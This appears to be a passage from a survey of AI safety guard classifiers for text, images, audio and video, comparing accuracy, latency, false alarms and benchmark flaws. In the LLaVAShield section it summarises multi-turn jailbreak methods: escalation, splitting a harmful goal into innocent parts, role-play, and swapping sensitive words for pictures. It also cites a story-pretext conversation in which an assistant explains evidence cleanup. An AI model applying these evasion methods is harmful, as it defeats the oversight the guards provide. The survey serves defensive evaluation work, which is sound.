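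On one RTX A6000 graphics card, GuardReasoner-VL wrote about 238 tokens and took 10.12 seconds per verdict, while ResponseGuard took 0.068 seconds, making it about 150 times as fast. A picture adds 0.088 seconds to ResponseGuard's time, which would make it about 65 times as fast.

### Why the reasoning guard did better on images

Na suspects that both guards process images poorly and that the missing analysis is not the cause. When GuardReasoner-VL gave its verdict, only about 6% of its attention (the weight it gives to each part of the input) was on the image, compared with 47% if its attention had been spread evenly. ResponseGuard's precision fell from 81.7% on text to 67.7% on images, while its recall fell much less, so its errors were mostly harmless pictures that it flagged. Na blames the vision encoders, which he says training left unchanged in both guards, but he didn't test this by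 training one. Liu and colleagues say they fine-tuned all of their model's parameters, which is hard to reconcile with an unchanged encoder.

The Eco version also gives a reason to doubt this explanation. It has the same base model and training data as the standard version. They differ in how much the penalty for mistakes shrinks when the reasoning is longer. On images alone, the Eco version scored 4 points lower, and the 7-billion-parameter Eco model scored 6 points lower than its standard counterpart. Poor vision can't easily explain a gap between two guards built on the same model. Chance differences between training runs could explain it, but the gap appeared at both sizes. Longer reasoning may therefore help with images that come without text.

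### Whether the analysis determines the verdict

Na also had GuardReasoner-VL write its analysis of the same inputs five times, with some randomness. The verdict differed between pairs of runs for 2.5% of text inputs and 7.8% of images. The length of the analysis was almost uncorrelated with whether the verdict was right (−0.03). Na concludes that the guard's verdict is largely set before it starts writing.

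Getting the same verdict on repeated runs shows that the exact wording of the analysis matters little. It doesn't show that the guard could have skipped the analysis, because reasoning that works should also produce stable verdicts, just as two people who add up the same column of figures will usually get the same total.

Na's earlier paper on text guards, *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), has better evidence. Na trained a simple classifier to predict a reasoning guard's verdict from its internal state at the end of its analysis. The classifier gave the same verdict, with almost the same confidence, when applied to the state near the start. This suggests that the text guard's verdict was set early, though the test doesn't cover images.

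### Controlled tests of reasoning on text

ResponseGuard and GuardReasoner-VL share training samples but differ in base model, size, training method and form of output. ResponseGuard's base model is newer, which could make up for its lack of reasoning. Na acknowledges that the comparison is not a controlled test. It shows that a guard that doesn't reason can match GuardReasoner-VL on responses, but not what reasoning adds to a particular model.

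Two text-only studies come closer by training the same base model on the same data with and without analyses. NVIDIA researchers Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien did this in *Safety Through Reasoning* (May 2025) with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Another model wrote the analyses after being given the correct labels. The researchers tested the guards on standard safety questions and on custom policies that could contradict the training rules, for example by allowing slurs in a game.

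| Guard | F1, standard tests | F1, custom policies |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without reasoning | 83.2 | 84.5 |
| Trained with full reasoning | 84.1 | 87.8 |
| Trained with one-sentence reasoning | 84.1 | 85.4 |
| Trained both ways, answering without reasoning | 84.7 | 85.5 |
| Trained both ways, answering with reasoning | 84.6 | 86.8 |

Full reasoning added about one point on the standard tests and three on custom policies. On the standard tests, one sentence of about 15 tokens worked as well as a full analysis of about 300. The guard trained both ways did slightly better than the other two on these tests, even when it gave its verdict immediately. So some of the benefit seems to come from training on analyses, and the operator can keep that benefit without making users wait.

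The custom-policy result is less certain. When Sreedhar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, they reported a gain of 2.3 points on the standard tests and only 0.3 on custom policies, yet they say that the same pattern held, especially on custom policies.

Na's study of text guards found no gain from reasoning. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without, averaged over three training runs. Model size may explain why these results differ from NVIDIA's, since small models in the LlavaGuard test also did worse when the explanation came first. But the training differed too, because NVIDIA filtered out poor analyses and trained for five passes through the data, while Na trained for one.

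### Stopping an answer while the model writes it

Because a ResponseGuard check takes a fraction of a second, the operator can run one each time the guarded model finishes a sentence. The software sends the guard the question, any picture and the whole answer so far. If the probability of harm reaches a threshold, the software stops the answer. Twenty checks on a text conversation would take about 1.4 seconds, far less than one GuardReasoner-VL verdict takes.

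Na reports that, with a threshold of 0.5, this method interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished and withheld 87.7% of the harmful text. Half of the interruptions came within the first 7% of the answer. Na attributes this to harmful answers usually being recognizable from the first sentence or two. The guard could also be reacting to the question, since harmful answers tend to follow harmful questions.

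The same setting interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers. If 1% of 10,000 answers were harmful, the system would stop 95 harmful answers and about 2,820 harmless ones, a precision of 3%. Repeated checks make it more likely that a harmless answer will be cut off, because a single false alarm ends it. With a false positive rate of 2% per check and independent errors, a harmless ten-sentence answer checked after each sentence would have an 18% chance of being cut off. Raising the threshold to 0.56 lowered the share of harmful answers interrupted only slightly, to 94.3%, but Na does not report the share of harmless answers interrupted at that threshold, which an operator would need to know before using the method with customers.

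ResponseGuard at least gives the operator a score to adjust. Its probabilities were close to the true rates on the test data, with an average error of 4.3 percentage points. For GuardReasoner-VL, 99.8% of the scores were practically 0 or 1, probably because the next word is nearly certain once the analysis has called something harmful. When Na limited the false positive rate to 1%, GuardReasoner-VL kept only about a tenth of its recall. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in text, where reasoning improved overall accuracy but could reduce recall under strict limits on false alarms. Operators often need those limits because harm is rare in real traffic.

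### When the extra time is worth paying

How much reasoning slows a guard depends on how researchers measure it. Na timed single verdicts, which is roughly what a waiting user experiences. Sreedhar and colleagues processed many requests together on eight data-centre graphics processors, and full reasoning raised the average time per item by 171%, from 0.019 to about 0.05 seconds. One-sentence reasoning raised it by 35%. Average time per item matters more to an operator checking a stored collection overnight, with no user waiting.

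For responses in a live chat, the evidence favours a fast guard, because reasoning brought no clear gain in accuracy and the delay rules out checks after every sentence. The case for reasoning is stronger for prompts with images, where GuardReasoner-VL was 4 to 5 points ahead and the system needs only one check before the answer begins. Reasoning may also help when an operator writes unusual rules, but given the Gemma result, the operator should test whether it does on its own model.

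Na suggests checking everything with a fast guard and sending only uncertain cases to a reasoning guard or a person. Excluding the half of the test cases on which ResponseGuard was least confident lowered its error rate from 17.2% to 5.5%. If an operator sent 5% of requests to GuardReasoner-VL, the average check would take about 0.6 seconds at the speeds Na reports, though checking each of those requests would still take ten seconds.

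An operator who wants reasons for human reviewers can also run the reasoning guard only on flagged items, after the system has acted. Reviewers should treat its analysis as an argument for the verdict and check it against the picture, because GuardReasoner-VL was trained on analyses that GPT-4o wrote to fit labels it already had. Liu and colleagues show examples of convincing analyses, but they didn't test whether such analyses help reviewers make better decisions.

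## Harm that appears only when image, text and earlier turns are combined, 2025 to 2026

If a teenager sends a classmate a photograph of a kitchen knife with the words "See you after school", the message is a threat. The photograph would be harmless with the words "Dinner at seven", and "See you after school" would be harmless with a photograph of a football. The Hateful Memes test measured this kind of harm, called compositional harm, in memes. Later researchers looked for it in requests to chatbots, where *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) was an early test, and in whole conversations.

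| | Harmless text | Harmful text |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless image** | A knife with "Dinner at seven" (safe), or with "See you after school" (a threat) | A knife with an explicit threat to stab someone |
| **Harmful image** | A photograph of a stabbing with "See you after school" | A photograph of a stabbing with an explicit threat |

In three of the four cells, a guard can classify the input correctly from the image or the text alone. The top-left cell is difficult because it contains both ordinary posts and compositional harm.

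An operator with separate image and text filters usually blocks a post if either filter flags it. This rule must fail on the threat in the top-left cell, which combines the knife with "See you after school". The image filter has to pass the knife to allow the dinner post, and the text filter has to pass "See you after school" to allow the football post, so both filters also pass the threat. Any threshold strict enough to catch the threat also blocks one of the harmless posts.

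Adding the two filters' scores can work better. If the knife picture and "See you after school" each score 0.4, and the other picture and caption score 0, a threshold of 0.6 catches only the threat. But adding scores can't work when the picture reverses which caption is harmful. "Safe to drink" is dangerous under a picture of bleach but true under a picture of tap water, while "poisonous" is true of the bleach and misinformation about the water. A guard has to judge each pair as a whole to get all four right.

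### How ShieldVLM compares picture and text

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ShieldVLM*, trained a guard for compositional harm, which they call implicit toxicity. Their dataset has 2,100 harmful pairs, half of them statements of the kind people post on social media and half prompts to a vision-language model. There are 300 pairs in each of seven categories: offensive content, discrimination and stereotypes, physical harm, illegal activities, morality violations, damage to privacy and property, and misinformation. They took 626 pairs from earlier collections and produced the rest as follows:

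1. GPT-4o listed harmful behaviours and situations in each category.
2. It split each one into a text and a description of a picture, both harmless on their own.
3. The image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew the picture.
4. GPT-4o checked the text and picture separately and then together, and revised them until they passed or reached a limit on the number of attempts.
5. The researchers and their colleagues reviewed the pairs and corrected those that failed.

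In one example, a user asks how to find the courage to overcome obstacles, and the image shows that the obstacles are a police cordon. Other pairs depend on cultural knowledge. One involves bringing chrysanthemums, which some cultures associate with mourning, to a wedding. Most of the models Cui and colleagues tested had trouble with pairs that relied on cultural knowledge or metaphor.

ShieldVLM is a version of Qwen2.5-VL 7B fine-tuned on 4,238 examples, half harmful and half harmless. Some are dialogues in which GPT-4o answered the prompts. The guard writes an analysis before its verdict. It examines the content and intent of the text and the picture separately, considers what the two together could lead to, and compares the result with the safety rules in its prompt.

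The table gives accuracy on the compositional test set. About half the items are harmful, so a guard that marked every item as safe would score about 50%.

| Guard | Statements | Prompts | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 50.1% | 50.0% | 50.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | – | 52.1% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, before fine-tuning | 55.7% | 65.7% | 51.2% |
| GPT-4o | 74.9% | 87.5% | 56.7% |
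| ShieldVLM | 89.1% | 91.2% | 74.8% |

Judging by the published scores, Llama Guard 3 Vision caught 9 of the 210 harmful prompts and 3 of the 126 harmful dialogues, with no false alarms. ShieldVLM caught 84% of the harmful prompts but 65% of the harmful dialogues.

The older guards applied partly different rules. Neither OpenAI's nor Meta's taxonomy has a general category for misinformation or bad manners, and OpenAI's service checks pictures for only six kinds of harm. In one published example, ShieldVLM flags a question because the question and its picture together could imply that penguins can fly. An operator might reasonably prefer a guard that allows this.

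ShieldVLM may also have learned to tell its training examples apart by source. The harmless statements came from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions, while many of the harmful ones had generated pictures, so a guard could separate them without combining picture and text. Cui and colleagues found some evidence of this when they retrained ShieldVLM to give only a verdict. Its average accuracy fell only slightly on compositional harm, from 85.0% to 84.2%, but fell from 89.2% to 83.7% on openly harmful material from other sources. They suggest the model had picked up "somewhat superficial patterns" associated with implicit toxicity.

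### Harm spread over a conversation

The test set for LLaVAShield, a guard that reads whole conversations with pictures, includes a conversation in which a user says he is writing a short story. He uploads a picture of a quiet alley and asks how heavy steel pipes are. In the next turn he uploads a picture of a full moon and asks how visible someone in the alley would be. Then he shows a forensic scene, and the assistant explains how an attacker might clean up the evidence.

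A guard that checks one turn at a time fails here for the same reason as the two separate filters. A novelist could ask any one of these questions, so a guard that allows each of them lets the whole sequence through. Lowering the threshold would block many ordinary questions about pipes and moonlight.

In *LLaVAShield*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2025) generated such conversations automatically. A language model wrote harmful goals covering 8 categories and 60 subcategories, and 348 passed screening. For each goal, a vision-language model played the user and tried to get GPT-4o or Qwen2.5-VL 72B to help. The simulated user could start with harmless questions and become more specific, split the goal into innocent parts, adopt a role, or replace a sensitive word with a picture. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5, and the software used these scores to choose which lines of conversation to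 continue. The team kept 756 harmful conversations, added 2,000 harmless ones from a public collection, and included altered copies to bring the total to 4,484.

Removing the pictures reduced the harm. When Huang and colleagues had the target models answer the same questions again without them, the number of replies scoring 4 or 5 fell from 652 to 411.

LLaVAShield gives separate verdicts on the user and the assistant, each with a category and a short rationale. An operator might suspend the user if the user is flagged and fix the guarded model if the assistant is flagged. To train the guard to separate the two, Huang and colleagues rewrote some harmful replies as refusals and relabelled the assistant "safe", leaving the user "unsafe". On a test of such conversations, accuracy was 95% with this training and 50% without it. A guard that labelled every user correctly but every assistant "unsafe"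 would also score 50%.

The main test set has 330 conversations. The table shows the share of harmful behaviour that each guard caught.

| Guard | Harmful users caught | Harmful assistants caught |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 7.7% | 17.1% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | – | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o | 44.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 60.6% | 64.3% |
| LLaVAShield | 91.8% | 87.6% |

OpenAI's service received only the assistant's text, because it accepts one image per request.

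Huang and colleagues also tested whether several narrow guards could together do LLaVAShield's job. On 129 conversations in which both sides were harmful, they ran LlavaGuard on the images, Qwen3Guard on the text and Llama Guard 4 on single turns. At least one of the three flagged 38.8% of the harmful users, while LLaVAShield flagged 89.9%. They conclude that many of the risks emerge only when images, text and turns are combined. However, some of the misses could be errors by weak guards, since nobody checked whether each part of every missed conversation was harmless on its own.

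A guard that receives the whole conversation can still miss harm if it classifies only the last message. In the main test, Llama Guard 4 received the earlier turns and caught 13 of 170 harmful users. On single turns it caught 33 of 129, probably because it had several chances to flag something.

Huang and colleagues marked every user in the generated conversations "unsafe" because they knew the attacker's goal, but a guard has only the words and pictures, and a real novelist might send the same ones. A guard can therefore score well on the test by flagging anyone whose questions follow this pattern, and the test includes no innocent writers who would be wrongly flagged. The guard did catch 15 of 16 harmful conversations that two experts wrote without following a set pattern, which suggests that it had learned more than the patterns in one model's attacks.

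### Tests that need only half the input

A test of compositional harm is supposed to require both picture and text, but a poorly constructed test can let a guard succeed using only one. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, found such shortcuts in all five public safety benchmarks they examined. In MSSBench, each of the 578 images appears with several requests but always has the same label, so a guard could learn which images are "unsafe" and ignore the requests. In VLGuard, a simple classifier using only coarse colour statistics separated safe from unsafe examples almost perfectly (ROC AUC 0.989).

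Pairing every picture with both a harmless and a harmful request prevents a classifier from relying on the picture alone, but it may still be able to rely on the text alone. Zhang and colleagues paired 198 pictures this way, then replaced the pictures with a blank grey square. A simple classifier using the internal state of Qwen3-VL 8B still reached an ROC AUC of 0.965, because the wording of the requests was enough to distinguish harmful from harmless ones.

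Their solution crosses two scenes with two requests, for example:

| | "Describe this dish" | "How should I serve this?" |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh food | Safe | Safe |
| Spoiled food | Safe | Unsafe |

To pass the test, a classifier must give the unsafe case the highest score in its group of four. A rule that uses only the picture scores both spoiled-food cases the same, and a rule that uses only the request scores both serving cases the same, so either rule finds the unsafe case at most half the time. The classifier on Qwen3-VL's internal state, which reflects both picture and request, found it in 95.8% of groups.

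Even this doesn't show that the model captured how picture and request interact, because Zhang and colleagues also processed the two separately, and a simple linear classifier given both results was right in 93.0% of groups. Such a classifier in effect adds a score for the picture to a score for the request, which is enough for spoiled food but not for the bleach and tap water. The classifiers also did poorly on other benchmarks, with ROC AUCs between 0.48 and 0.67. Zhang and colleagues tested the internal states of general-purpose models, so these results show how to test a guard but not how well any guard would do.

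Another approach is to record which part of the input is harmful. HoliSafe, a benchmark described in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), labels the image, the text and the combination separately. Ant Group's SingGuard-Bench, presented in *SingGuard* (2026) along with a guard that follows written policies, does something similar on a larger scale, with 13,677 image-text examples, of which 6,487 are unsafe. For the compositional cases, its developers started with a harmful intention and split the evidence between image and text, so connecting the two often takes several steps or specialist knowledge. The labels distinguish these cases from those where the image, the text or both are harmful on their own.

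A tester can then calculate recall for the compositional cases alone. Overall recall can hide failures on these cases. If they make up 10% of the harmful pairs, a guard that misses all of them and catches 95% of the rest still has an overall recall of 85.5%. *MSTS* (2025) is a smaller test of 400 prompts, each of which needs both picture and text to convey its full unsafe meaning. Even the best safety classifiers performed inadequately on it. *MSTS* also found that some vision-language models gave safe answers only because they had failed to understand the prompt.

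### Better understanding or more flagging

A guard can catch more compositional harm by interpreting the image and text together or by flagging more inputs of every kind. False alarms on harmless material help show which it is doing. The table compares LLaVAShield with GPT-5-mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model given the same instructions. The VLGuard figures for harmless pairs are calculated from the published precision and recall.

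| Test | LLaVAShield: harmful caught | LLaVAShield: harmless flagged | GPT-5-mini: harmful caught | GPT-5-mini: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVAShield's own test, users | 91.8% | 0% | 60.6% | 0% |
| VLGuard, single image-text pairs | 98.7% | 35% | 76.8% | 2% |
| Real chatbot conversations, users | – | 15.1% | – | 3.8% |
| Real chatbot conversations, assistants | – | 13.0% | – | 8.3% |

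On its own test, LLaVAShield caught far more harmful conversations than GPT-5-mini and raised no false alarms on users. But the harmless conversations came from a different source from the harmful ones, so it could have done this just by telling the sources apart. On other data, much of its advantage came with more false alarms. It wrongly flagged about 193 of VLGuard's 558 harmless image-text pairs, compared with about 10 for GPT-5-mini. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 pairs were harmful, LLaVAShield would catch 99 of them and raise about 3,400 false alarms, while GPT-5-mini would catch 77 and raise about 180. In real conversations, LLaVAShield flagged one harmless user in seven. Huang and colleagues call this rate "within a practical range", but it would probably be too high for an operator who blocks every flagged user.

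ShieldVLM's results on harmless content are more mixed. On its own test, it wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless statements, 1% of prompts and 16% of dialogues. On the openly harmful set, which drew on other sources, it wrongly flagged 13% of harmless statements, 1% of prompts and 4% of dialogues. Its gains on prompts therefore did not come from flagging everything, but neither set can show whether the guard would pass the same picture with an innocent request.

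A guard can also score well by flagging everything. *SingGuard* reports that LlavaGuard reached a user-side F1 of 0.68 on LLaVAShield's conversations, compared with 0.37 for Llama Guard 4. The user side was harmful in 170 of the 330 conversations, so a guard that flagged every conversation would get the same 0.68. To check for this, an operator can take the image-question pairs a guard flags, pair each image with an ordinary question and each question with an ordinary image, and count how many of the new pairs the guard still flags.

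## Moderating speech and sound: transcripts against native audio classifiers, 2024 to 2026

"See you after school" can become a threat if the speaker says it in a menacing voice. An operator can check a recording by transcribing it with speech recognition software and passing the transcript to a text guard, or by using a native audio classifier, which judges the sound itself.

Transcription is the easier choice for an operator that already runs a text guard, particularly since OpenAI's moderation service doesn't accept audio. But OpenAI couldn't have used a transcript to detect when GPT-4o's voice drifted from the preset ones, because a transcript doesn't record what the voice sounds like.

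### What a transcript leaves out

*GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu et al.) lists hostile tone, urgency and background sound among the information that transcription discards. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) adds the speaker's age and identity, and harmful sounds that contain no words.

| Lost in the transcript | Example | What the text guard receives |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "See you after school" said as a threat | Harmless words |
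| The speaker's age | A child's voice speaking sexual text | Text that an adult service might allow |
| The speaker's identity | A politician's cloned voice giving the wrong election date | A false claim without its apparent source |
| Sounds other than speech | Gunfire or a scream | Nothing |

Suppose 40 of 100 harmful clips are harmful only in their sound. Even with a flawless transcript and text guard, the operator catches at most 60, and lowering the guard's threshold doesn't help. A more realistic text guard that catches 90% of those 60 would catch 54. Adding a native audio classifier that catches 80% of the other 40 would bring the total to 86.

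The figure of 40 is made up, and the real share surely differs between a voice-cloning service and a podcast platform. Kang and colleagues' test set can't be used to estimate that share, because they kept harmful clips only if ordinary transcript moderation had failed to flag them.

### How AudioGuard combines words and sound

AudioGuard uses both methods on each recording:

1. SoundGuard, a native classifier, gives the recording a score between 0 and 1 for each of a list of voices and sounds. It consists of a small classification network on top of ECAPA-TDNN, an existing audio encoder for recognising speakers.
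2. The speech recognition model Whisper transcribes any speech.
3. TextGuard, a fine-tuned version of Google's language model Gemma 3, scores the transcript for 15 kinds of harmful content, such as fraud, harassment and sexual content.
4. The software compares the scores with a list of rules in order of priority. Each rule leads to an action such as allowing the clip, blocking it or sending it to a reviewer.

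A rule applies only if every score it names reaches its threshold:

(each sound score in the rule ≥ its threshold) and (each content score in the rule ≥ its threshold)

For example, a rule might block a clip if "child's voice" and "sexual content" both score at least 0.5. A clip with scores of 0.8 and 0.7 is blocked. A child reading homework aloud might score 0.8 and 0.05, and an adult reading an erotic novel might score 0.1 and 0.9, so neither clip is blocked. The operator can add or change rules without retraining either classifier, and a voice-cloning service that only needs to screen speakers can run SoundGuard alone.

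The rules can use only the labels that the two classifiers produce. SoundGuard's labels cover more than 6,000 public figures, children's voices, and six groups of sounds: gunfire and explosions, distress, sexual sounds, forced entry, struggles, and crashes. None of them describes the tone of ordinary speech, so AudioGuard would probably pass the spoken threat about meeting after school. AudioGuard also has no label for a private person's voice cloned to deceive a relative. The public-figure label records whose voice the audio resembles, not whether the recording is genuine, so a real interview could also trigger it.

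### What AudioSafetyBench contains

Kang and colleagues based their harm taxonomy on the published rules of more than 20 audio platforms, including Spotify, Zoom, Discord and Twitch, then made recordings to fit it. They used language models to write the scripts and speech software to read them in children's voices, cloned celebrity voices or ordinary voices. They took gunshots, screams and similar sounds from public sources and sound-effect libraries, and some clips mix these sounds with speech.

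The English part of the AudioSafetyBench test has 13,535 clips. For spoken content, it pairs 4,275 harmful clips with 4,275 harmless ones chosen to cause false alarms, such as news reports and safety training that mention sensitive subjects. Three annotators checked the clips, and the team kept only those on which all three agreed. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the borderline cases that a moderator would find hardest.

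### AudioGuard against general-purpose audio models

Kang and colleagues compared AudioGuard with general-purpose models that accept audio. They asked each model to identify the speaker as a particular celebrity, a child or unknown, and to classify the content. An answer counted as correct only if both the sound and content labels were right. For clips without speech, only the sound label mattered. The average in the table covers these three test sets and four earlier ones, including AdvWave, which Kang and Li had helped create.

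| | Speech | Sounds without speech | Generated voices (ElevenLabs) | Average of seven tests | Seconds per clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioGuard | 83.2% | 87.6% | 89.0% | 87.1% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3 | 35.7% | 74.9% | 73.2% | 74.0% | 3.2 |
| GPT-Audio | 28.9% | 72.0% | 40.0% | 67.2% | 2.5 |
| Gemma 3n | 19.4% | 37.9% | 42.7% | 52.4% | 0.8 |

The large gap on speech comes almost entirely from identifying voices. When Kang and colleagues scored only content judgements, Gemini 3 was right on 93.4% of these clips and TextGuard on 93.6%. An operator that doesn't need to know who is speaking would gain little accuracy on this test by choosing AudioGuard.

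Identifying the speaker is also an unusual task for a general-purpose model. Developers may even train such models not to do it, much as Meta treats naming a person in a photograph as a privacy violation. The published prompt also disadvantaged the general models on sounds without speech, because its categories include violence and weapons but not crashes or forced entry.

Some of the published figures contradict each other. A score that requires both labels to be right can't be higher than the score for the sound label alone, yet on the ElevenLabs clips AudioGuard scores 89.0% for both labels and 79.0% for sound alone. On clips without speech the two scores should be identical, but Gemini 3's are 74.9% and 57.3%. AudioGuard's lead on those clips could be 13 points or 30, but its lead on speech, more than 47 points, is the same in both sets of results.

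An operator also can't predict the number of false alarms from accuracy alone. If TextGuard misclassified harmful and harmless English speech clips at the same rate, its false positive rate would be 6.4%. In a set of 10,000 clips with 100 harmful ones, it would catch about 94 of the harmful clips and wrongly flag about 634 others, a precision of 13%. Ordinary recordings should cause fewer false alarms than clips chosen to look suspicious, but nobody has measured how many fewer.

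AudioGuard's speed advantage is uncertain too. Kang and colleagues ran AudioGuard on their own graphics card but reached Gemini 3 and GPT-Audio over the internet, so the times for those two include network delay. Gemma 3n was faster than AudioGuard, though far less accurate.

### Which parts of AudioGuard matter

Kang and colleagues didn't test the whole system with SoundGuard or TextGuard removed, so readers have to infer the value of each part from its separate score. Using a larger audio encoder, WavLM-Large, in SoundGuard raised accuracy from 83.2% to 85.3% on speech but lowered it from 89.0% to 84.5% on the ElevenLabs clips.

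The thresholds had a much larger effect. Average accuracy on the three AudioSafetyBench sets was 86.6% with every threshold at 0.5, 82.3% at 0.3 and 80.9% at 0.7, but it dropped to 35.8% at 0.1 and 40.4% at 0.9. An operator that wants very few false alarms may have to set thresholds near 0.9, where the guard is much less accurate.

### Transcription errors, noise and language

A speech recogniser can drop or change the one word that makes a sentence harmful. Kang and colleagues therefore converted training text into synthetic speech, transcribed it, and trained TextGuard on the transcripts, which contained typical recognition errors. Its accuracy on content rose from 90.2% to 93.6% on the speech clips and from 93.2% to 95.9% on the ElevenLabs clips, a reduction in errors of more than a third in each set.

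Synthetic voices usually speak clearly, so tests with them are weak evidence of how well the guard handles mumbling or a strong regional accent. Kang and colleagues report no results by accent. If a recogniser transcribes one group's speech poorly, the text guard could miss more of that group's threats and wrongly flag more of its harmless remarks. To check for this, an operator would need recordings from its own users, labelled by accent.

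Background noise lowered AudioGuard's accuracy only modestly, from 83.2% to 79.3%, when the researchers mixed one of ten noise recordings into the speech clips. They don't say whether the drop came from worse transcripts or from worse performance by SoundGuard.

Changing the language had a much larger effect. TextGuard, trained only on English examples, had an F1 of 0.862 in English, 0.692 in French, 0.621 in Chinese and 0.562 in Hindi. In each of the other 16 languages, the English training still raised F1 by 0.13 to 0.17 over the Gemma model without safety training. Kang and colleagues see this as evidence that developers can use less labelled data in other languages. But in most of these languages, the trained guard scores below the 0.657 that the untrained model reached in English. Software translated the test scripts and read them aloud, so translation errors may account for part of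 the drop.

### One model for text, images, video and audio

OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni each replace the separate classifiers with one model that takes the recording directly as input. Different teams built the two guards, but both fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni, a general-purpose model for text, images, video and audio, in sizes of 3 and 7 billion parameters. Both guards produce written explanations of their verdicts, and GuardReasoner-Omni generates its reasoning before the verdict.

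About a tenth of OmniGuard's training examples are audio. Of these, 13,617 are English clips from MuTox, a collection of speech labelled for toxicity, and the other 10,000 are written prompts converted to synthetic speech. The audio in GuardReasoner-Omni's 181,000 training samples comes from MuTox and two collections of attacks on audio models.

The second team also trained its guard to reason briefly. A fully correct answer starts with a reward of 1, and loses up to 0.4 if it runs past 250 tokens:

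penalty = 0.4 × tanh((length − 250) / 250)

A correct answer of 375 tokens loses about 0.18 for its length. An answer with a mistake has no length penalty, so the guard can still reason at length about difficult cases. The penalty cut the average output from 280 tokens to 177 without lowering F1.

The table gives F1 on harmful prompts in audio, with Qwen3-Omni, a general-purpose model of 30 billion parameters, for comparison.

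| Test | GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Jailbreak-AudioBench | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| VA-SafetyBench | 98.5 | 94.9 |
| Nemotron | 80.3 | 82.4 |
| MuTox | 45.4 | 35.2 |
| **Weighted average** | 86.0 | 83.6 |

The first two tests can't distinguish between the models, because the general-purpose model already scores almost 100. AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100. On the English clips in MuTox, a much harder test, OmniGuard 7B had an F1 of 43.7, compared with 38.7 for GPT-4o. The published scores imply that OmniGuard caught no more than about 61% of the toxic clips. Its F1 was 87.8 on prompts converted to synthetic speech.

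High scores on synthetic speech mainly show that a guard can understand spoken words, which it could also get from a transcript. GuardReasoner-Omni is also meant to interpret tone and background sound, but none of its reported tests isolates clips with harmless words and a threatening voice. Its developers trained it on SACRED-Bench, a set of attacks that combine speech with other sounds, but report no results on that set. Their worked examples cover only text, images and video.

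OmniGuard's results also suggest that training on audio made little difference. A version trained without any audio averaged an F1 of 65.1 on the two audio tests, while the versions trained on everything averaged 65.1 and 65.8, depending on size. Qwen2.5-Omni could already understand speech, and the guard could apparently learn most of what it needed for these tests from written examples.

### Whether covering everything costs accuracy

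Neither team trained the same model on only one kind of input, which would directly test whether handling more kinds makes a guard less accurate. Comparisons with narrower guards give mixed results. On text prompts, GuardReasoner-Omni 7B had an average F1 of 82.0, compared with 84.3 for the best text-only guard, Qwen3Guard, and 80.0 for GuardReasoner-VL 7B, which handles text and images. On responses from the BeaverTails text collection, GuardReasoner-Omni scored 72.3 and GuardReasoner-VL scored 83.3. The guards differ in training data and base model, so the extra kinds of input may not explain the differences in scores.

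On LlavaGuard's image test set, OmniGuard 7B scored 73.5 and LlavaGuard itself scored 79.6. OmniGuard did better on the other two image sets. But the OmniGuard paper lists equal numbers of training and test images for each of the three sets. This may be an error in the table, or it may mean that the guard was trained on the test images.

Guard classifiers seem to be less accurate when the same content is spoken rather than typed. The Nemotron audio test appears to be a spoken version of the Aegis 2.0 text test, since both have 1,928 prompts and 813 responses. GuardReasoner-Omni 7B had an F1 of 86.5 on the typed prompts and 80.3 on the spoken ones. On responses, its F1 was 85.9 for text and 80.1 for speech. Transcribing the recordings and passing the text to the same model would show whether a transcript avoids that loss, but the team didn't try it.

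### Video as a series of pictures

An image guard can check a video by looking at separate frames. In the GuardReasoner-Omni paper, a video counted as harmful if the image guard flagged any of 16 evenly spaced frames. This gives each harmless video 16 chances of a false alarm. With a false positive rate of 2% per frame and independent errors, 28% of harmless videos would be flagged. The true figure would be lower because neighbouring frames look alike. Checking frames separately also loses their order, so it can miss a guide to assembling a dangerous device if no single frame looks harmful.

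On UCF-Crime, a set of surveillance videos, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 8.2 with this method, and GuardReasoner-VL 7B had 76.1. GuardReasoner-Omni 7B, which processes the frames as a sequence, had 89.9. SafeWatch, a guard built specifically for video, had an accuracy of 96.4%, compared with 89.7% for GuardReasoner-Omni. GuardReasoner-Omni was trained on one frame per second and at most 128 frames, so it could easily miss something that appears for less than a second.

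### Sound and video together

Some video generators now accept any mix of text, pictures, speech and video as instructions and produce a video with sound. *MULTI2AV-SAFETY* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well guards screen such requests. Its 11,024 harmful requests cover all 11 combinations of two or more kinds of input. Every input is harmless on its own in 1,450 requests, some inputs are harmful in 7,224, and all are harmful in 2,350. Three experts checked the AI-generated material.

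The table shows the share of harmful requests each guard caught and the share of 550 harmless requests it flagged. GuardReasoner-Omni is the 3-billion-parameter version, and PerceptGuard is the researchers' own guard.

| | Qwen3-Omni | GuardReasoner-Omni | PerceptGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of input | 63.1% | 73.9% | 84.3% |
| Three kinds | 55.2% | 61.7% | 91.9% |
| Four kinds | 52.6% | 61.2% | 95.9% |
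| Harmless requests flagged | 10.2% | 24.0% | 8.6% |

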